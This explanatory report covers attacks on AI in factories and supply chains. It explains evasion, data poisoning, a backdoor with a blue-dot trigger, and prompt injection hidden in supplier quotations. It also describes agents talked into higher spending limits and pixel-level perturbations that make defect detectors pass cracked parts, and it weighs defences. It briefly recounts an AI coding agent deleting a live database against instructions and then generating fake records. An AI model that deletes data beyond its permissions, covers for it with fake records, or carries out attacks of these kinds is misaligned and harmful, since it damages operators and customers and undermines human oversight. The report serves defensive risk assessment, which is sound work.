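# Manipulation of AI in manufacturing and supply chains: defective parts, disrupted logistics and how to guard against both

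## Where AI decides in factories and supply chains, and how it can be misled

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to inspect parts, read supplier documents, forecast demand, place orders and route freight. All of these tools depend on outside data, such as a photograph, a scanned certificate or last month's sales figures. Wrong data can produce wrong results that cause physical harm, such as a cracked part in a customer's machine or a warehouse full of stock that nobody needs. Sometimes people cause these results deliberately, by altering a tool's input during use or by corrupting the tool during training. Most wrong data probably has ordinary causes, such as dirt, typing errors and badly labelled files.

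### The path of one part

In an example supply chain, a foundry casts an aluminium pump housing, a pump maker machines it and builds it into a pump, and a distributor sells the pump. AI may decide or advise at seven points in this chain, listed here from the pump maker's point of view.

| Decision | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier choice | Quotations, prices, delivery history, news | A ranking of foundries, with risks | A buyer, who awards the contract |
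| Certificate checking | The foundry's material certificate, often a scan or PDF | A record of alloy, strength and batch, and a match or mismatch with the specification | A goods-in clerk or the stock system, which releases or holds the batch |
| Incoming inspection | Photographs or X-ray images of the castings | A score, and from it a pass or a reject | A sorting gate or an inspector |
| End-of-line inspection | Photographs and test readings of the finished pump | A score, and from it a pass or a reject | A sorting gate, then the shipping department |
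| Demand forecasting | Past sales, open orders, planned promotions | Expected sales per day or week | A planner or the ordering software |
| Ordering | The forecast, stock levels, delivery times | A proposed or finished purchase order | A buyer who approves it, or software that sends it |
| Routing | Addresses, due dates, carriers' offers, vehicle positions | A carrier and a route | A dispatcher or the transport software |

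Kaysun, a plastics moulder in Wisconsin, already uses AI to help choose suppliers. According to Insight on Business, when tension around the Strait of Hormuz threatened the supply of resin, its director of purchasing, Heather Kinzel, used it to put together a risk assessment with potential suppliers in six hours, work that might once have taken two weeks. Kinzel told the magazine that users still have to check their facts.

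In the usual layout for automated inspection, described in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025), a camera photographs goods on a conveyor, a decision station checks the images for defects, and the results go to a quality-control centre. In circuit-board manufacturing, a component can pass under the camera and into assembly in less than ten seconds, so it isn't practical for a person to approve each result. The system can make two kinds of error: an escape, where a defective part passes inspection and moves on to the next process or the customer, and a false reject, where a good part fails inspection.

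Planning tools use one another's output. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes this at Microsoft, which buys servers for its own data centres. Business groups submit their needs, and the supply chain team combines them into a demand plan for roughly the next year. Optimisation software then turns the demand plan into a fulfilment plan, which sets the hardware supplier, delivery date and exact data centre position for each request. Human planners confirm the fulfilment plan and make sure it is carried out. If someone inflated a request, Microsoft would receive more servers than it needed unless a planner noticed the error.

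### How the three kinds of tool work

An image model converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describe its content, then calculates a single score from them. Many inspection models are anomaly detectors, which their makers train mainly on good parts so that the score measures how far a new part departs from those. They train on good parts because a factory seldom has enough pictures of defective products, which are rare and varied (Efe and Temizel, 2026, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*).

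The software turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a pass threshold. Suppose good housings mostly score between 5 and 30 and the plant rejects everything above 40. A cracked housing that scores 70 goes to the reject bin. One with fine porosity that scores 35 passes, which makes it an escape. Raising the threshold to 50 would cut false rejects but let more defects through, and lowering it would do the reverse. Anyone who can edit the threshold can therefore change what the factory ships without touching the model.

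A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting, word by word, what should follow the text it has received. To check a certificate, the pump maker's software sends the model the certificate's text and a request to fill in certain fields. The model returns a structured record with, say, a batch number and a tensile strength of 260 megapascals, and ordinary code then compares that strength with the minimum on the drawing. The weakness is in the first step, because the pump maker's request and the foundry's words reach the model as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

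Microsoft's planners use an LLM in a more limited role. The model translates a planner's question into a query or a small change to the planning model, and the company's database or optimisation software supplies the figures. This makes invented numbers less likely, but if the LLM mistranslates the question, the planner can still get a correct answer to a different question. An LLM agent can also act through software, for example by placing an order.

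A forecasting model estimates future sales from past ones. By itself the estimate moves nothing; an ordering rule turns it into a quantity. A common rule is:

order = daily forecast × delivery time in days + safety stock − stock on hand − stock already on order

With a forecast of 40 housings a day, a delivery time of 10 days, a safety stock of 100, 250 on the shelf and 150 on the way, the rule orders 100 housings. If a false or duplicated customer order pushes the forecast to 60 a day, the rule orders 300. The order triples although the forecast rises by only half, because the rule multiplies the extra 20 a day by the 10-day delivery time while the stock it subtracts stays the same. Such swings can grow further as orders pass from retailer to wholesaler to factory (the bullwhip effect). A hard limit, a fixed rule outside the model that the model cannot override, would stop this order if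 the plant set the maximum at 200.

### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, such as image models and forecasts, from generative AI, such as language models, and notes that predictive systems still dominate industrial use. Four of its attack classes matter most in a factory.

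Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. Someone with access to the inspection computer might intercept the picture of a cracked housing between the camera and the model and make changes too faint for a person to notice, bringing its score below the threshold. The model is unchanged and scores the next unaltered picture as usual.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training images, labels or records so that the model learns the wrong rule. If an employee labels pictures of porous castings as "good" before the yearly retraining, the new model will treat porosity as normal on every shift.

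A backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when a particular trigger is present. Suppose a contractor preparing the training pictures adds some of defective housings with a dot of blue paint and labels those pictures "good". The model may then pass any housing with a blue dot while judging all the others correctly, and an acceptance test without blue dots will not reveal the problem.

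A prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads that the model treats as an instruction or correction. A foundry could hide a line in its quotation, invisible on the printed page, that leads the buyer's model to rank that foundry first. The attacker needs no access to the buyer's computers, since suppliers already send quotations. The possible damage depends on what the model is connected to. Vassilev's slides on company use of LLMs show a model connected to documents, databases, the web and other programs, where it can generate e-mails and trigger further software. If misled, such a model could send false e-mails or trigger the wrong software, as well as return a bad ranking.

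These attacks, especially evasion, are easier with white-box access, which means knowing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to a picture lower the score fastest. Without them, the attacker must try variations and observe the model's outputs, or practise on a similar model and hope the attack also works on the real one. Plants that build their inspection on a freely downloadable model should assume that outsiders already know much of it.

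An attacker may also prefer to make an inspection system reject good parts rather than pass defective ones. If the system rejects good housings all morning, the production line stops. NIST's scheme classifies such an attack as an availability violation, and one that gets defective parts passed as an integrity violation.

### Why honest errors belong in the same analysis

Vassilev and his co-authors exclude accidental flaws, such as inaccuracy, from their classification. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it suits a factory less well, because staff see a strange result before they learn, if they ever do, whether anyone intended it.

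Accidental errors and attacks also enter AI systems through the same inputs. A smear of coolant on the lens and a tampered picture both reach the model through the image feed. Some foundries report tensile strength in thousands of pounds per square inch. Software that expects megapascals would treat a sound casting reported as 38 in that unit (about 260 megapascals) as far too weak, and a forged figure would appear in the same field. When a distributor's system sends an order twice, the duplicate raises the forecast just as a fake order would.

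For this reason, many checks catch both mistakes and manipulation. A test for implausible strengths stops the unit mistake and the clumsier forgeries, and comparing order numbers stops duplicates from either source. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that an LLM at Microsoft compares successive demand plans and e-mails planners a list of each change, who made it and possible errors. Microsoft built this to save planners several days of work, but it would be equally useful against a padded request.

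Changing the lighting or zoom of a photograph can make an inspection model much less accurate, even when the part itself is the same. Efe and Temizel tested this on a standard set of product photographs in which the defects are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly darkened each test picture, zoomed it out or left it alone. They measured accuracy by AUC, a score for how well a model ranks defective products above good ones, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. The AUC of two leading detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3%. Any threshold strict enough to catch half of the defects in unaltered pictures would now have rejected many good products.

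*NFAD* (2026), a paper on the same problem, explains that new lighting or a new camera position moves the numbers that describe good parts away from those the model learned, so the shift itself counts as an anomaly. Efe and Temizel's own alternative supports this explanation. They trained a classifier on good pictures and artificially edited faulty ones, so it doesn't score a new picture by its distance from the good ones. Even when its training included no darkened or zoomed-out pictures, its AUC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%.

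All of these changes were simulated, and real ones may do less harm. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports results for six detectors under both simulated and real changes. Simulated noise, blur and distortion lowered their AUC by 17 to 42 points. Real changes of lighting, camera angle and background, in photographs of aero-engine blades, lowered it by 2 to 12 points. The two tests used different pictures, and the detectors started from lower scores on the blades, so the gap is only weak evidence that real changes do less harm. A plant would do better to measure the effect on its own line than to rely on figures from either test.

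Real change also tends to be slow. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a factory that inspects magnetic tiles, where the sensor ages, the light varies with the seasons and each batch of material looks a little different. The system then gradually rejects more good tiles, and it is tempting to loosen the threshold, which lets defective ones through.

Business records are often messy too. Manufacturers Alliance's *The Great Acceleration* (2026) reports that 63% of manufacturers said their data needed clean-up and mapping before AI pilots could start, and only 3% said it needed none. MSA Safety, a maker of safety equipment, had brought about 80% of its corporate data into one place and still found conflicts between its planning and customer systems. Gartner (2026), the research and advisory firm, warns that information from trading partners is also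 often incomplete or unreliable. Cleaning this data would help security as well, because an attacker's false record is harder to spot among many other errors.

Checks designed to catch honest errors also catch some manipulation, but an attacker can study them and work around them. For example, staff can send a known defective part through inspection (a seeded defect). A miss will reveal a dirty camera lens and may reveal poisoned training, but the test will not reveal a backdoor unless the part happens to carry the trigger. Similarly, someone who knows the maximum order can stay just below it week after week. Defences against honest error are still a sound first layer, provided that some of the checks are hard to predict.

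### How far the tools act without approval

How much AI decides on its own differs sharply between inspection and planning. In the *Survey* (2026) by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, a division of the US National Association of Manufacturers, 76% of respondents use vision systems and 66% use machine learning. Not every vision system contains a trained model, and the survey does not distinguish systems that operate a reject gate from those that only alert an inspector. On fast lines, however, such equipment is normally meant to sort products automatically.

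Agents are much rarer. Manufacturers Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 100 manufacturing leaders in early 2026. About 6% had AI agents in live production, 32% were running pilots and 39% were looking for suitable workflows. Even an agent in live production may need a person's approval for every order.

RELEX, which sells planning software, asked about approval more directly. It says the research firm Researchscape surveyed 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains for it in January 2026. In RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), 54% prefer AI to recommend and people to decide. Only 10% would let AI decide without a person, but it is unclear which decisions they would hand over. RELEX refers in one place to critical decisions without human review and in another to "some decisions", while SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* describes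 them as "fully independent", and these are very different permissions. Respondents were also saying what they would accept, which may not match what their software already does. In the same survey, 41% were applying AI to logistics and routing.

Gartner found similar caution among 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025. Of these, 17% were redesigning their processes around AI at once, and the other 83% were adding it step by step. Gartner (2026) also predicts that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention, but the firm advises on such projects, and today's figures are far lower.

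Human approval can be a weak check. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that Microsoft's planners often could not see why the optimisation software had made a particular choice, and that getting an explanation from the engineers could take days. The company's LLM now answers many of these questions immediately, with an accuracy of around 90% in the version they describe. A planner who relies on it to decide whether to approve a plan is checking one model with another that may also be wrong.

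## Finding the decisions worth attacking and the people who could reach them

Most plants can't guard every AI decision equally well, so they need to rank them. Car-parts makers already use a similar method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers rate each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how likely the plant is to notice it. An attacker may well choose a failure that has never happened before, so for deliberate attacks it is more useful to ask who could cause a failure than how often it is likely to happen.

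### Ranking the decisions

The ranking should list wrong answers rather than tools, since one tool can fail in several ways. For example, passing a defective part and rejecting a good one differ in harm and in how soon someone notices. The team then scores each wrong answer from 1 to 3 on four questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm would it do? | Extra cost | A stopped line, here or at the customer | Possible injury |
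| Who can influence the input? | A few employees with special permission | Many employees, or a contractor | Outsiders, in the ordinary course of business |
| Would a later check catch it? | Yes, on every item | On some items | No |
| How long would it stay hidden? | Up to a day | Up to a month | Longer |

Multiplying the four scores gives a total between 1 and 81. The total only ranks the list, so a 54 is not twice as bad as a 27.

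Teams are most likely to fool themselves on the third question. A later check counts only if it could detect this particular error, and a second camera running the same model probably could not. The second question also needs care, because actual access often differs from access on paper. Purchasing departments normally have different people create an order, confirm that the goods arrived and approve the invoice. Nanda's *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* describes buyers who both created orders and confirmed that the goods arrived. Auditors noted the gap, but nobody closed it. An AI agent can inherit the same gap. It works through a software account that may not appear in the company's report on conflicting duties, so the team should list software accounts alongside people.

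### A worked example

Suppose a company machines brake caliper brackets from iron castings, 600 an hour, 16 hours a day, 20 days a month. An anomaly detector checks photographs of every finished bracket for cracks. A language model reads the foundries' material certificates, and software releases each batch whose figures match the specification. Purchasing software forecasts demand from customers' electronic orders and buys castings without anyone's approval. The company, its staff and its scores are invented.

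| Wrong answer | Harm | Who can influence it | Later check | Time hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate reader releases weak iron | 3: brackets could break | 3: the foundry writes the certificate | 3: photographs don't show weak metal | 3: until brackets break in use | 81 |
| Inspection passes cracked brackets after someone alters images or training labels | 3: brackets could break | 2: line staff, maintenance contractor | 3: the customer doesn't look for cracks | 3: until brackets break in use | 54 |
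| Inspection passes cracked brackets after someone loosens the threshold | 3: brackets could break | 2: engineers, and the vendor by remote access | 3: the customer doesn't look for cracks | 2: a monthly review compares reject rates | 36 |
| Ordering software buys too few castings | 2: the line stops | 3: customers send the orders | 2: a planner reviews the main items weekly | 2: until stock runs low | 24 |
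| Ordering software buys too many castings | 1: surplus stock | 3: customers send the orders | 2: a planner reviews the main items weekly | 2: until the lorries arrive | 12 |
| Inspection rejects good brackets | 2: the line stops | 2: line staff, maintenance contractor | 1: an inspector re-examines every reject | 1: rejects pile up within the hour | 4 |

The certificate reader scores highest, although the camera looks like the more critical machine. The foundry has a reason to misstate the strength of its iron, it writes the certificate itself, and no later step measures strength. The company could add a check cheaply by testing the hardness of one casting from every batch on arrival, since hardness gives a rough indication of strength. Goods-in staff should choose the casting so that the foundry can't supply a good one for the test. The later check would then score 2 and the time hidden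 1, and the total would fall from 81 to 18.

Multiplying the scores would put a possible injury below a shortage of castings, so the company should rank everything with a harm score of 3 separately and deal with it first.

If one bracket in 200 has a crack, the line makes three cracked brackets an hour. An inspection system that stopped catching them would release 24 in an eight-hour shift and 960 in a month. Reviewing the reject rate every shift rather than every month would therefore greatly limit the damage from a loosened threshold. It would help less against someone who altered a few pictures a day, because the reject rate would hardly change.

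### Who might act, and what each can touch

The same company can then consider who might cause these wrong answers. People's access matters more than their character, because a trusted supplier's documents reach the model even if the supplier never cheats.

| Who | What they might want | What they can touch |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier with substandard goods | Acceptance and payment | Certificates, quotations, the castings, any samples it sends |
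| An insider under output pressure | Orders out on time, a bonus | Thresholds, training labels, test records, which parts go under the camera |
| A thief | Money or goods | Invoices, bank details, false orders, delivery addresses |
| A competitor | The company's contracts | Public web pages, sham enquiries and orders, an employee it recruits |
| A state | Disruption, or a hold on a defence supplier | Networks, software updates, suppliers' systems |
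| A software vendor, or someone who has broken into one | A system that appears to work well, or access to many customers at once | The model, its updates, default settings, remote access |
| Nobody | Nothing | Every input, through dirt, wear, wrong units and duplicate records |

The rows for the competitor, the state and the vendor are based on what each could reach, not on documented cases in factories. A brake-part maker with no defence work might reasonably spend little on the state as a separate threat, since careful control of updates and remote access would help against both a state and a careless vendor.

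Criminals already trick companies into paying invoices to the wrong account, usually by e-mail, and AI may make this easier. Nanda points out that if an agent can both read supplier documents and edit supplier records, a manipulated PDF could lead it to change a supplier's bank details without anyone reviewing the change. Thieves who want goods rather than money can target freight.

"Nobody" belongs in the table because software can do serious damage without an attacker. Nanda recounts how, in July 2025, an AI coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database when it was supposed to make no changes, then generated 4,000 fake records. That agent did not handle purchasing, but an ordering agent with unrestricted access to live records would carry a similar risk.

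### Three frauds that needed no AI

There is much better evidence about suppliers and insiders, from cases that ended in court. For 19 years, SAPA Profiles, which made aluminium extrusions near Portland, Oregon, falsified tensile tests, in which a machine stretches a metal sample until it breaks and measures the force. The US Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes how a plant manager led a scheme from about 1996 to 2006 to change failing figures by hand before they went onto certificates. From about 2002 to 2015, Dennis Balius, who supervised the testing laboratory, led a scheme to change results in the company's computer system. He also told staff to run the test machines too fast and to cut samples in ways that broke the testing standard.

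Balius admitted that he falsified results when the shipping department asked him to rush an order, because on-time delivery helped him and other employees earn bonuses. The US Department of Justice's *Former Supervisor at Portland, Oregon-Area Manufacturing Company Pleads Guilty* (2017) reports that his employer counted more than 4,000 alterations, which allowed over $6.8 million in sales.

The investigation that exposed the scheme began with two failed rocket launches. NASA lost its Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and its Glory satellite in 2011, when the shell protecting each satellite failed to separate from the rocket. NASA's earlier reports gave no root cause, but after several more years its investigators blamed SAPA's aluminium, which the rocket's maker had used in the joint meant to break open. They put the loss at more than $700 million. In April 2019 SAPA agreed to pay $46 million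 to resolve criminal charges and civil claims. The company disputes that its metal caused the failures, and the settlement did not decide the point. Balius received three years in prison.

At Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals group, the practice was older and more widespread. Staff changed inspection data to match customers' specifications or made up figures for products that nobody had measured. This affected 605 customers and began in the 1970s, according to BloombergQuint's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct*. Kobe Steel (2018) acknowledged that two executive officers had learned of the falsification while working at the plants and did not report it to their division head. The company also admitted accepting orders with specifications that its plants could not reliably meet.

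After a group company broke an industrial standards law in 2016, Kobe Steel's head office widened its quality audits and then told about 100 sites to compare a year of test reports with the original test data. The company's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) explains that the aluminium and copper business started early and found the altered data at the end of August 2017. The departments that did the testing stayed out of the review as far as possible. Even so, someone at one extrusion plant interfered with it, and the company handed the inquiry to outside lawyers.

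Prosecutors indicted Kobe Steel in July 2018, and in March 2019 a court fined it 100 million yen, or about $900,000 (Kobe Steel, 2019). The case covered only a small part of the misconduct, about 300 false certificates from three plants over one year (The Japan Times, 2019). Most of the metal seems to have been safe. By March 2018 the company had completed safety checks for 520 of the 525 customers it had first announced. A part can miss its specification without being dangerous, which is one reason people who falsify records can persuade themselves they are doing no harm.

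AOG Technics was a much smaller operation, an aircraft-parts trader that Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran from his home in Surrey, England. He altered genuine airworthiness certificates on his computer and invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on e-mails and documents. Between January 2019 and July 2023 he sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, mostly for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The fraud came to light when an airline asked Safran, the supposed source of a part, whether its certificate was real. Regulators issued alerts and airlines grounded aircraft. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months on 23 February 2026.

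In AOG's case, parts worth £6.9 million caused estimated losses of over £39.3 million. If NASA is right about its rockets, the losses in SAPA's case were far larger relative to the value of the parts. A plant that ranks its decisions by what an attacker could earn will underrate some of them, so the harm score should reflect the plant's own losses and those of its customers.

These frauds also justify the certificate row's score of 3 for time hidden in the brake-part maker's table. They lasted four and a half years, 19 years and several decades. Frauds caught within a week rarely reach a court or a newspaper, so these durations aren't typical, but they show how long a false document can go unchallenged. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, said the agency could not retest every component and so paid suppliers to test and certify some of them.

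An AI certificate reader would probably have passed most of this paperwork, because the forgeries were made to look correct. The evidence that exposed them was outside the certificates, in Kobe's raw test data, Safran's records and the wreckage of NASA's missions. A certificate check needs evidence from a source that the supplier does not control.

Both metal producers turned to automation afterwards. SAPA installed equipment to automate its tensile tests. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018) lists the ease of falsifying results as a direct cause and commits the company, as far as possible, to automating testing and no longer letting one person enter data alone. These measures make it harder to type in a false number but do less against Balius's other methods, because an automatic system will still record the result of a badly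 cut sample. In AI inspection, an insider could do the equivalent by choosing which parts go under the camera or by changing the threshold, so the plant needs to control both.

### How much evidence there is for attacks on AI tools

There is far less evidence about attacks on AI in factories and purchasing departments, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against them. In the most widely repeated story, which has at least three versions, a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent approved $5 million of fraudulent orders.

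*Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, a page by the security vendor Stellar Cyber, gives the fullest account. In it, an attacker spent three weeks sending a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent apparently helpful "clarifications" about its spending limits. By the end, the agent would approve any purchase under $500,000 without human review, and the attacker placed ten false orders worth $5 million in all. Stellar Cyber calls this a real example from 2026 but names neither the manufacturer nor a source.

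Hughes, in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, tells nearly the same story and adds that the messages were e-mails from vendors. Hughes, who offers paid reviews of companies' AI agents, describes the attack as documented but cites no source. Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026) describes several agents whose stored memory the attackers manipulated and gives their real limit as $10,000. It cites research that Zenity Labs supposedly published in April 2026, but a search for it found nothing.

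The numbers don't quite add up either, because ten orders that are each under $500,000 must total less than $5 million. The figures may have been rounded, or someone may have made up a neat example.

The dates on Stellar Cyber's page are another reason for doubt. A copy saved on 1 September 2026 cites research from October, November and December of that year. It also dates a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup to September 2026, although the case was already public in 2024. Perhaps someone updated an older article by changing the years. If so, the purchasing story may be older than 2026, but it still wouldn't be linked to a named company.

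The story has no known original source, so it is best treated as a scenario. It is plausible, because an agent that takes its spending limit from messages and memory can end up with a false limit. A hard limit in the purchasing system would block the orders regardless of what the agent had stored. The story shouldn't be listed as a known loss in a risk assessment or used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

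Stellar Cyber tells a second story with the same weaknesses. A mid-sized manufacturer supposedly lost $3.2 million after attackers compromised the supplier of the AI model behind its vendor-checking agent, which then approved orders from shell companies. The manufacturer noticed when its inventory counts fell. If confirmed, this would be a rare case of an attack through a software vendor, but the company is again unnamed.

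Other accounts are no better supported. Deloitte lists as a "real-world example" an agent that awarded a contract to a shell company with fake quality certificates, which stopped production for six weeks. Deloitte gives no company name or date, and the surrounding text is written as comedy. In Russia, CNews' *«Кросс технолоджис»: ИИ-модели становятся этапом в атаках на цепочки поставок* reports two security firms' claim that attackers falsified orders and disrupted a supply chain's logistics. The victim is unnamed. The attackers used AI as a tool, but the firms do not say that an AI system was deceived. One of the firms, Cross Technologies, says attacks on AI models in supply chains are not yet widespread but are growing quickly.

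The strongest sign that criminals are trying to mislead AI agents comes from outside manufacturing. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Attackers hid instructions in web pages, and AI agents that read the pages made unauthorised payments. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents should not be treated as its official view. A purchasing agent that looks up suppliers on the web would be open to the same method.

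None of these accounts identifies a manufacturer whose AI tool was deliberately manipulated. Establishing whether a confirmed case exists would take a systematic search of incident databases and regulators' reports, and even that could miss many cases. Companies have little reason to publicise such a loss, and some would mistake it for an honest error. The brake-part maker might never be able to tell the two apart unless it had kept the original pictures, the model version and a record of every threshold change.

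## How altered images and sensor readings make an inspection model pass defects

One of the worst outcomes in the brake-part maker's ranking was an inspection system passing cracked brackets because someone had altered the images. In tests on several public sets of product photographs, researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice can make a detector rate defective parts above good ones. The published defences restore only some of the lost accuracy. The researchers altered image files rather than parts, so their results apply to an attacker who already has access to the camera feed.

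### How a faint change lowers the score

According to *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024), most anomaly detectors work in one of two ways. Some redraw the picture of a part. They are trained only on pictures of good parts, so they redraw a good housing accurately and a cracked one badly, and the anomaly score is the difference between the picture and the copy. Others turn the picture into numbers and measure how far those numbers are from the ones for good parts.

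*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) uses a detector of the second type. The detector cuts each picture into 1,024 small squares, and DINOv2, a freely downloadable image model, turns each square into 384 numbers. For each square, the detector then finds the most similar square in a few reference pictures of good parts and records the distance between the two sets of numbers. The part's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so whether the part passes depends on about ten squares. A small crack can therefore raise the score even if the rest of the part is perfect.

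To get the part passed, an attacker has to shrink those few distances without visibly changing the picture. As an optimisation problem, this is:

minimise s(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, s is the detector's score and ε is the most any pixel value may change. Colour pictures usually store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value move by at most two steps. A person viewing the altered picture would still see the crack and probably wouldn't notice the change.

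Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Suppose a cracked pump housing gets a defect score of 70, the plant rejects everything above 40, and one step in any value moves the score by 0.0001. Moving every value two steps in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by about 39 points to 31, and the housing would pass. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by less than 0.1, which is one reason ordinary camera noise does much less harm.

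Real models don't respond this evenly, so the best direction shifts as the picture changes and the attacker has to keep recalculating it. Recalculating is easiest with white-box access. The detector that Khan and Krawczyk used is awkward to attack even with that access, because the closest reference square can switch abruptly. They therefore trained a small stand-in model to predict the distances, using 50 further pictures of good parts. It was accurate enough for the attack to fool the real detector. Their attack also used a map of each defect's location, which someone trying to ship a particular cracked part would probably know.

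### What an AUC of 0 means

Cao and Lin's team tested five detectors on pictures of toothbrushes from MVTec AD, a public set of photographs covering 15 products and materials. The detectors' AUCs were between 85.3% and 100% on unaltered pictures, and all five fell to 0% after white-box attacks that changed each pixel value by no more than 2/255.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. At 0%, every defective toothbrush scored lower than every good one. This is worse than guessing because the attack both lowered the scores of defective toothbrushes and raised those of good ones.

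An inspection model can still reject defective parts when its AUC is 0%. Suppose an attack lowers a cracked housing's score from 70 to 45 and raises a good one's from 20 to 50. This reverses the ranking, but a threshold of 40 still rejects both housings, so the line stops and no defect passes. Someone who wanted to ship defective parts would alter only the pictures of those parts. To judge that risk, a plant needs to know what share of altered pictures of defective parts would score below its own threshold, which AUC doesn't measure.

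The weakness clearly extends beyond toothbrushes, a small category from which alone we could infer little about castings. When Cao and colleagues repeated the test on all 15 categories, the five detectors' average AUCs fell from between 85.4% and 99.2% to between 0% and 2.3%. They also tested four of the detectors on VisA, a set of 12 objects that includes four circuit boards, and none kept an average above 0.7%. The size of the weakness can vary by product, however. On BTAD, which covers three industrial products, the averages fell to between 0% and 15.2%, and the highest single result was 43.2%, for one detector on one product.

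Other detectors have the same weakness. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven that had no special protection, allowing changes of up to 8/255. On the MVTec AD dataset, all seven had AUCs of at least 98.0% on clean images and at most 13.7% on altered ones. High accuracy on clean images did not make a detector resistant. GLASS, the most accurate of the seven, fell from 99.9% to 6.7%.

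### Why cleaning the picture first can backfire

If an attacker has added a faint pattern to the picture, one defence is to filter it out before inspection. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove random noise, can do this. The software adds noise to the incoming picture to mask the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes both the noise and the pattern.

A filter that cleans tampering from images can also erase a defect, because both are small departures from what the model expects. Cao and colleagues show a piece of leather whose colour defect disappears during cleaning, so the detector receives a picture of good leather. They measured the effect by placing such a filter in front of CFA, the most accurate of their five detectors on clean MVTec AD pictures. The filter cleans more strongly when it uses more noise steps.

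| Noise steps | Toothbrushes, clean AUC | Toothbrushes, attacked AUC | All 15 categories, clean AUC | All 15 categories, attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 95.0% | 47.8% | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 50.6% | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 74.7% | 34.2% | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 47.5% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 36.4% | 19.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |

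None of these settings is much use. With 50 steps, the detector ranks attacked pictures no better than chance and is about 14 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. With 300 steps, it does worse than chance on unaltered pictures of toothbrushes.

The filter's effect varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. With only five steps, it worked well on bottles, with an AUC of 99.8% on clean pictures and 93.0% on attacked ones. On screws, the same setting cut the clean AUC from 95.5% to 64.2% and gave no protection. Perhaps the defects on the screws were about as fine as the detail that the filter smoothed away. A plant that adds noise reduction or heavy compression for any reason should therefore test on its own parts how many defects it misses before and after the change.

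Cao and Lin's team used the same tool better in a method they call AdvRAD. It cleans the picture and then scores the difference between the original and the cleaned version. If cleaning removes both the defect and the attacker's pattern, the difference stays large and the part correctly fails inspection. AdvRAD's average AUC on MVTec AD was 93.9% on clean pictures and 81.1% under attack. It did fairly well on fasteners, falling from 99.3% to 87.6% on screws and from 91.0% to 85.9% on metal nuts. But on pills it fell from 94.4% to 39.0%, so a good average doesn't guarantee good results on a particular product.

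An attacker who knows about the defence can also adapt to it. AdvRAD adds different random noise each time, which makes its response harder to predict. When the attack averaged over many responses, AdvRAD's AUC on VisA fell from 81.3% to 73.9%.

Averaging the score over many randomly disturbed copies of a picture can also give a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes. For bottles, one version of AdvRAD had a guaranteed AUC of 92.0% against changes of overall size 0.1, but no guarantee at 0.2. A version with more random noise had a guaranteed AUC of only 12.4% at 0.2, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 66.5%. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 produces an overall change well over ten times larger than either limit.

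### Training on altered pictures

In adversarial training, developers alter images to fool their own model while they train it, and add those images, correctly labelled, to the training data. This suits classifiers that learn from both good and defective parts better than anomaly detectors, which learn only from good parts and so have no altered images of defects in their training data.

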